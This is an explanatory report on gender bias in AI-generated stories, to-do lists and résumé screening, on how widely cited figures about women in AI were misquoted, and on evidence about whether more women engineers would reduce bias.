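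Gadhia and colleagues' findings on variety were closer to those of the older study. The base model's narratives about women were more varied than those about men, but tuning added much more variety to the narratives about men, which ended up more varied. A developer who checked only how many women appeared would have missed this.

Other studies of AI-written fiction also find many women characters. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) reports a gender difference of only about 2% across 25 occupations, with women over-represented more often than men in every model. Differences by ethnicity exceeded 10%. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of animal stories, cites earlier research in which ChatGPT over-represented women in some male-dominated fields as well as in traditionally female ones, perhaps because its developers had tried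 to avoid bias.

### Other languages

Fixes that work in English may not work in other languages. *Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025) examines South Asian stereotypes in text that models wrote in ten languages. The bias was strongest in to-do lists, where the models used words such as "clean", "chore" and "housewife" for Hindu and Muslim women but linked men only weakly to providing for a family. To-do lists are a useful test because people ordinarily ask chatbots to plan someone's day and are unlikely to be thinking about stereotypes when they do.

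The bias also depends on the task. According to *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026), models reproduce a country's gender patterns when researchers ask about them directly, but lean towards men when they write media content in local languages. A government that tests a chatbot only by asking about men's and women's roles could therefore miss that the articles it writes include too few women.

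### Hiring

Stories and to-do lists are easier to study than decisions, but a biased decision can keep someone from getting a job. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) simulated job application screening and found significant gender and racial discrimination in some systems, especially against Black men. The University of Washington, where Wilson is a doctoral student, reported that three language models favoured names associated with women only 11% of the time and names associated with white people 85% of the time. The models did not necessarily favour men in the other 89% of comparisons, since some may have shown no clear preference.

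Other researchers have found the opposite. Gadhia and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark called JobFair, in which commercial models ranking résumés consistently favoured women across several industries. They suggest that tuning can over-correct. The method may also matter. Wilson and Caliskan studied retrieval, in which software typically compares the embeddings of a résumé and a job description, much as in the Ada-002 test. A chatbot that scores résumés has usually gone through more tuning, so the two could easily be biased in different directions.

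Gender bias can also vary with race, so a single average for women can mislead. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), which describes a study of five leading models, recommends careful trials and human oversight for this reason. Oversight may help less than employers hope. In another University of Washington experiment, 528 people chose among job candidates, with and without advice from a simulated AI system. They showed little racial bias without the advice, but copied the system's bias when they received its advice.

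An employer can't tell from any of these studies whether its own software favors men or women. It could find out by submitting the same résumés under men's and women's names and comparing the scores. If women score higher, that is gender bias too, and the men who lose interviews because of it have the same complaint as the women Amazon's program marked down.

### The "133 AI systems"

UN Women used older evidence when it warned about AI and gender in June 2026. Its statement, published by UNRIC, opens with a study that found gender bias in 44% of 133 AI systems. In the UN News article *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals*, Carmo (2026) repeated the figure without a date as a sign that the problem is widespread.

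The figure comes from *When Good Algorithms Go Sexist* (2021), by Smith and Rustagi, two researchers at the Haas business school of the University of California, Berkeley. They published it more than a year and a half before ChatGPT came out, and their cases go back to 1988. As they explained in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they collected about 133 systems already known to be biased in some way, rather than testing a sample of AI systems. Of the systems they collected, 59 (44%) showed gender bias, and 34 showed both gender and racial bias.

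So the 44% is a share of biased systems, and it can't show how common gender bias is among AI systems in general. *Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers' public list of cases from the Berkeley Haas Center for Equity, Gender & Leadership, says it is a collection of documented examples. UN Women's later *Artificial intelligence and gender equality* credits the Berkeley centre but omits this qualification, describing the 133 simply as "AI systems".

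The same UN Women statement says that about 20% of language models' responses were sexist when researchers asked the models to complete sentences about men or women. The number, the task and the examples match the 2024 study's result for Llama 2. UN Women applied a result from one untuned 2023 model to "LLMs" in general, in a warning about the AI people were using in 2026.

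## How few women work in AI, and would more women make AI less biased?

Women hold between 22% and 31% of AI jobs, depending on the source, and a smaller share of the senior ones. Most of the figures that Ramos and UNESCO quoted in 2022 and 2023 were already several years old, and some were quoted as measuring something different from what they originally measured. The most direct experiment on whether hiring more women would make AI systems less biased suggests that the data matter much more than the programmer's sex.

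### Where the figures came from

Ramos gave four of the figures below in her 2022 article, and UNESCO gave the other three when it launched Women4Ethical AI in 2023.

| Women's share | Of what, as quoted | What the number originally measured | Year of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | AI professionals (Ramos) | LinkedIn members who list AI skills | 2018 |
| 13.83% | AI paper authors (Ramos) | Authors of AI preprints, with gender inferred from names | 2019 and earlier |
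| 18% | Authors at leading AI conferences (Ramos) | Authors at 21 conferences | 2018 |
| 2% | Venture capital (Ramos) | Money for start-ups founded by women, in any industry | 2019 |
| 20% | Technical staff at machine-learning companies (UNESCO) | Unclear | Unclear |
| 12% | AI researchers globally (UNESCO) | Authors at three conferences | 2017 |
| 6% | Professional software developers (UNESCO) | Unclear | 2019 or earlier |

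The 22% figure comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Gender Gap Report 2018*, for which LinkedIn counted members whose profiles listed skills such as machine learning. The count leaves out people who don't use LinkedIn and includes data analysts and teachers as well as engineers. The share had stayed between 21% and 23% for four years. Ramos quoted the 22% figure in the present tense in 2022, and a UNESCO fact sheet used almost the same words, according to FOSSlife's *UNESCO Report Highlights Gender Disparities in Tech*. The fact sheet also repeats an estimate by Silicon Valley recruiters that women are often less than 1% of applicants for technical AI jobs, which is hard to believe if they are 22% of the profession.

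Nesta, a British research foundation, calculated the 13.83% figure in 2019. Its researchers searched a large online archive of preprints (papers posted before peer review) and used software to infer each author's gender from their name. They kept only results with a confidence above 80%, which probably excluded more authors from countries where first names reveal less about gender. The equivalent share across science and engineering was only slightly higher, at 15.5%.

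Element AI (2019), a Canadian company, found that women were 18% of the authors at 21 leading AI conferences in 2018. Its count for the year before found 12%, but covered only three conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The increase is weak evidence of progress because the company added 18 conferences between the two counts. *AI's Gender Imbalance*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, credits the earlier count to Element AI and the magazine Wired.

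### How the figures changed in the retelling

The expert paper that Ramos co-wrote in 2022 correctly describes the 12% as the share of women among authors at three machine-learning conferences in 2017. UNESCO's launch statement applies the figure to AI researchers "globally", almost certainly drawing on the same source. VentureBeat (2019) was already describing Element AI's result as 12% of "AI researchers" in April 2019. UNESCO used that wording the same year in *I'd Blush if I Could*, its publication on digital assistants with female voices, as ISE Magazine's *New Recommendations to Improve Gender Equality in Digital Professions* reported. *I'd Blush if I Could* also contains the 6% for software developers and a comparison of patent filings that reappears in the launch statement, so UNESCO seems to have copied all three from it.

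The 18% figure also refers to conference authors in Ramos's article, which is the group Element AI had counted, but to "key speakers" in the expert paper. A conference invites a few well-known people to be key speakers, while thousands of authors submit papers and many never give a talk.

The figures of 12%, 18% and 22% for women's share can all be right, because they describe different groups. Suppose 1,000 people in a city list AI skills on LinkedIn, and 220 of them (22%) are women. Of the 1,000, 100 publish at AI conferences, including 18 women (18%). Fifty publish at the three big machine-learning conferences, including six women (12%). Presenting the 12% as the share of all researchers would be a mistake.

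UNESCO's statement gives no source for the 20% or the 6%. The nearest match for the 20% is in *AI's Rise Exposes Gaping Gender Gap*, a Manufacturing Business Technology article about the 2018 NeurIPS conference. It reports that women make up 20% or less of the engineering and computing staff at major technology companies, which are not the same as machine-learning companies.

The 6% figure is hard to reconcile with the others. Women held 23% of technical roles at both Facebook and Apple, according to the World Economic Forum (2021), and Ramos says women make up a quarter of the technology workforce. UNESCO should provide a source for the 6% figure or stop using it.

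The venture capital figure is at least consistent with the 2.3% that the Forum's 2021 article gives for start-ups led by women in 2020. But neither figure is specific to AI, and both are shares of money rather than of companies. A few very large investments in firms run by men would lower the percentage even in a year when investors backed more women.

### The figures for 2025 and 2026

Women were 29.4% of the LinkedIn members who listed AI engineering skills in 2025, up from 23.5% in 2018, according to the World Economic Forum. The figure published in 2018 was 22%, and the difference may be because LinkedIn now uses a different list of skills. The Forum's *Gender Parity in the Intelligent Age* (2025) reports that the gap narrowed in 74 of 75 economies, so the "hardened talent gap" that the Forum saw in 2018 has started to close, but slowly. If women's share kept rising at the same rate,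 it would reach half in about 2049.

People who list an AI skill may not have an AI job, though. The Forum suggests that women may under-report their skills, which would make their true share higher. But AI became fashionable after 2022, and some people who have since added it to their profiles may do little AI work.

*AI's Missing Link* (2024), an independent count by the European policy institute Interface, is less encouraging. It found that women were 22% of nearly 1.6 million AI professionals. Interface selected people by job title as well as skills, and estimated gender from first names. The 2018 figure was also 22%, but the two counts used different methods and covered different people, so they don't show that women's share stayed the same over those six years.

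UN agencies disagree about women's share of the AI workforce. In February 2026, UN Women put it at 30%, and women's share of AI research positions at 16%, according to Women Entrepreneurs Review's *UN Women Warns Gender Gap in AI is Hardwiring Bias into Tech* (2026). In June, Carmo attributed the 30% to the International Labour Organization. UNDP, the UN's development agency, gave 22% in *AI, gender bias and development* (2025). A few months later, UNDP's *AI should not leave women behind* gave "less than a quarter" and added that the gap is growing. A minister who reads both agencies' pages could conclude either that women's share is rising or that it is falling.

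The newest large study is LinkedIn's report of August 2026, which covers about 15,000 companies in 27 countries. Women held 27% of AI roles at AI companies and 31% at other companies, such as banks, hospitals and retailers (Carrier Management, 2026).

Women were 26% of the people hired into AI roles in the United States in 2025, compared with 50% for other roles, according to WomenTech Network's *Women in AI Statistics 2026* (2026). If new recruits are about as male as the existing workforce, hiring alone won't close the gap. In Europe, McKinsey's *Women in tech and AI in Europe* found that women's share of technology roles fell between 2022 and 2025, although more women were graduating in technical subjects.

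### Senior jobs and research

Estimates vary less for leadership jobs. Women hold 13% of executive positions at AI companies, according to HR Brew's account of the LinkedIn report. Interface found that they held less than 14% of senior executive roles in AI, and The Guardian Nigeria's *Women make up less than 30% of global AI workforce* gives about 15% for leadership positions. For comparison, women hold 22% of top executive jobs across technology, information and media.

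Reports of LinkedIn's figures differ on what they measure. HR Brew describes a gap of about 15 percentage points between top management at AI companies and at comparable companies outside AI. Fortune (2026) uses the same number to compare top management with lower-level jobs. Fortune also says that women "make up" 20% of heads of AI and 18% of members of technical staff, a common title for researchers and engineers at AI companies. WomenTech Network makes the narrower claim that these are shares of American hires in 2025.

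Figures on research are harder to update. The OECD reports that women co-authored fewer than 40% of AI publications in 2023, while men contributed to about 90%. This can't be compared directly with Nesta's 13.83%, because the OECD counts papers with at least one female author, while Nesta's figure is the share of authors who are women. If ten papers have five authors each, and four of the papers include one woman, women co-authored 40% of the papers but are 8% of the authors.

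UN Women's figure of 16% for research positions may also be old. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) gives women's share of tenured and tenure-track professors specialising in AI at 17 universities as 16.1%. If the 16% comes from that report, it describes a small group of academics about six years ago.

The older numbers are still roughly right in showing that men are a large majority, especially among researchers and executives. For today's workforce, LinkedIn's 27% to 31% or Interface's 22% is a better figure to cite, along with which people it covers. The 12% and 18% belong in a history of the field, since they describe who published papers before most people had heard of a language model.

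### Would more women make AI less biased?

UNESCO says in its launch statement that a lack of diversity among programmers "leads to biased AI tools". UNDP makes a more modest claim, that women do not inherently build fairer systems but a more diverse industry is more likely to notice and remove biases. Interface similarly expects that if more women work in AI, they will push for better data over time, but says they "won't automatically fix existing biased data sets".

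Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested the strong claim. They recruited about 400 machine-learning engineers, 29% of them women. Most were attending a university bootcamp, and some were freelancers. Each engineer wrote a program to predict how well people would do on a maths test from the kind of personal details found in a job application.

The researchers randomly varied what the engineers received. Some got training data from an unrepresentative selection of people, much as an employer might have if it knew scores only for the applicants it had hired. Others got representative data. The rest got the unrepresentative data with a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and some of them also got a short guide to correcting the problem. The programs then made predictions for 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew. The researchers also checked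 whether a prediction changed when they altered only the person's recorded gender.

Most of the bias came from the data. Engineers who had representative data wrote less biased programs, and about a third of the benefit came from better data leading them to work harder. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women's programs were less biased than men's. Engineers who showed little bias on a psychological test about gender and careers did not write less biased programs either.

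Mixed teams could still have an advantage, because two men's programs tended to make similar mistakes, while a man's and a woman's mistakes were uncorrelated. This matters if a company averages two programs' predictions. When both have random errors of the same typical size, and r is the correlation between those errors, then:

typical error of the average = typical error of one program × √((1 + r) ÷ 2)

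Suppose each program is typically wrong by 10 points. Averaging their predictions reduces the typical error to about 7.1 points if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to about 9.5 if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging doesn't remove a shared bias, though. If both programs rate women 5 points too low, so does the average. The experiment therefore supports mixed teams as a way to make predictions more accurate, which is different from making them fairer.

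The reminder that some engineers received made their programs more accurate, but mainly by reducing random error rather than bias. Most engineers didn't follow the guide, but those who understood it did reduce bias. A company that has only poor data needs people who know how to correct for it, and it can train both men and women to do that.

The experiment could not show whether a woman in a meeting would have asked for better data or objected to the product altogether, because the engineers worked alone on a task that someone else had chosen. It included only about 115 women, so it could also have missed a small difference. The programs were simple predictors, so the results may not apply to chatbots, whose behaviour also depends on the people who rate their answers.

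Some indirect evidence supports the modest claim. Nesta found that British AI papers with at least one female co-author were more likely to deal with subjects such as fairness and health. Women may raise these subjects, or they may more often work in branches of AI where the subjects come up anyway. The finding also doesn't show that such papers lead to fairer products. Nesta's report, *Gender Diversity in AI Research*, says that the assumption that more diversity would directly make AI research more inclusive "remains untested".

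Individual cases show that it matters whether someone notices a bias. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini began to study bias in face recognition after software failed to detect her own face. Interface borrows her term "exclusion overhead" for the extra trouble people face when designers didn't consider them. But Buolamwini was a student at the time and did not work for the companies whose products she later tested. Her example supports letting outsiders test AI systems at least as much as it supports changing who builds them.

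The evidence therefore counts against the strong claim, while the modest claim remains plausible but largely unproven. Researchers could test the modest claim by giving the same faulty data set to all-male, all-female and mixed teams and recording how many teams of each kind report the fault before they finish.

### Fair access to good jobs

Ramos's argument from justice does not depend on whether women write fairer code. A woman who loses an AI job because of her sex loses the money and influence that come with it. These jobs are well paid. According to LinkedIn, a head of AI typically earns $236,000 a year, a director of AI around $300,000 and a member of technical staff roughly $245,000.

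Women may also have more to lose from AI in other lines of work. According to the World Economic Forum's 2025 paper, they hold 57% of the American jobs that LinkedIn expects generative AI to disrupt and 46% of those it expects AI to enhance. If AI removes office jobs that women tend to hold and creates engineering jobs that go mostly to men, women's access to the new jobs becomes more important.

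Hiring women mainly to reduce bias could even hurt them. They would have to show that their presence makes a product fairer, a test that male engineers don't face. It could also leave women responsible for problems that everyone on the team should be checking for.

Fair access does not require that exactly half of AI engineers be women, because some of the gap exists before anyone applies for a job. According to Ramos, 8.2% of male graduates earn degrees in information and communication technology, compared with 1.7% of female graduates. If equal numbers of men and women graduated, women would earn about 17% of these degrees. An employer that hired from that group without discrimination would still hire mostly men.

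But degrees explain only part of the gap. McKinsey found no link across European countries between women's share of technical graduates and their share of the technology workforce. Women are more than 40% of AI professionals in Latvia and Finland but only about 20% in Germany, according to Interface, so a large male majority is not inevitable. A company can check whether its own hiring and promotion contribute to the gap by comparing women's share of its qualified applicants with their share of interviews, job offers and promotions.
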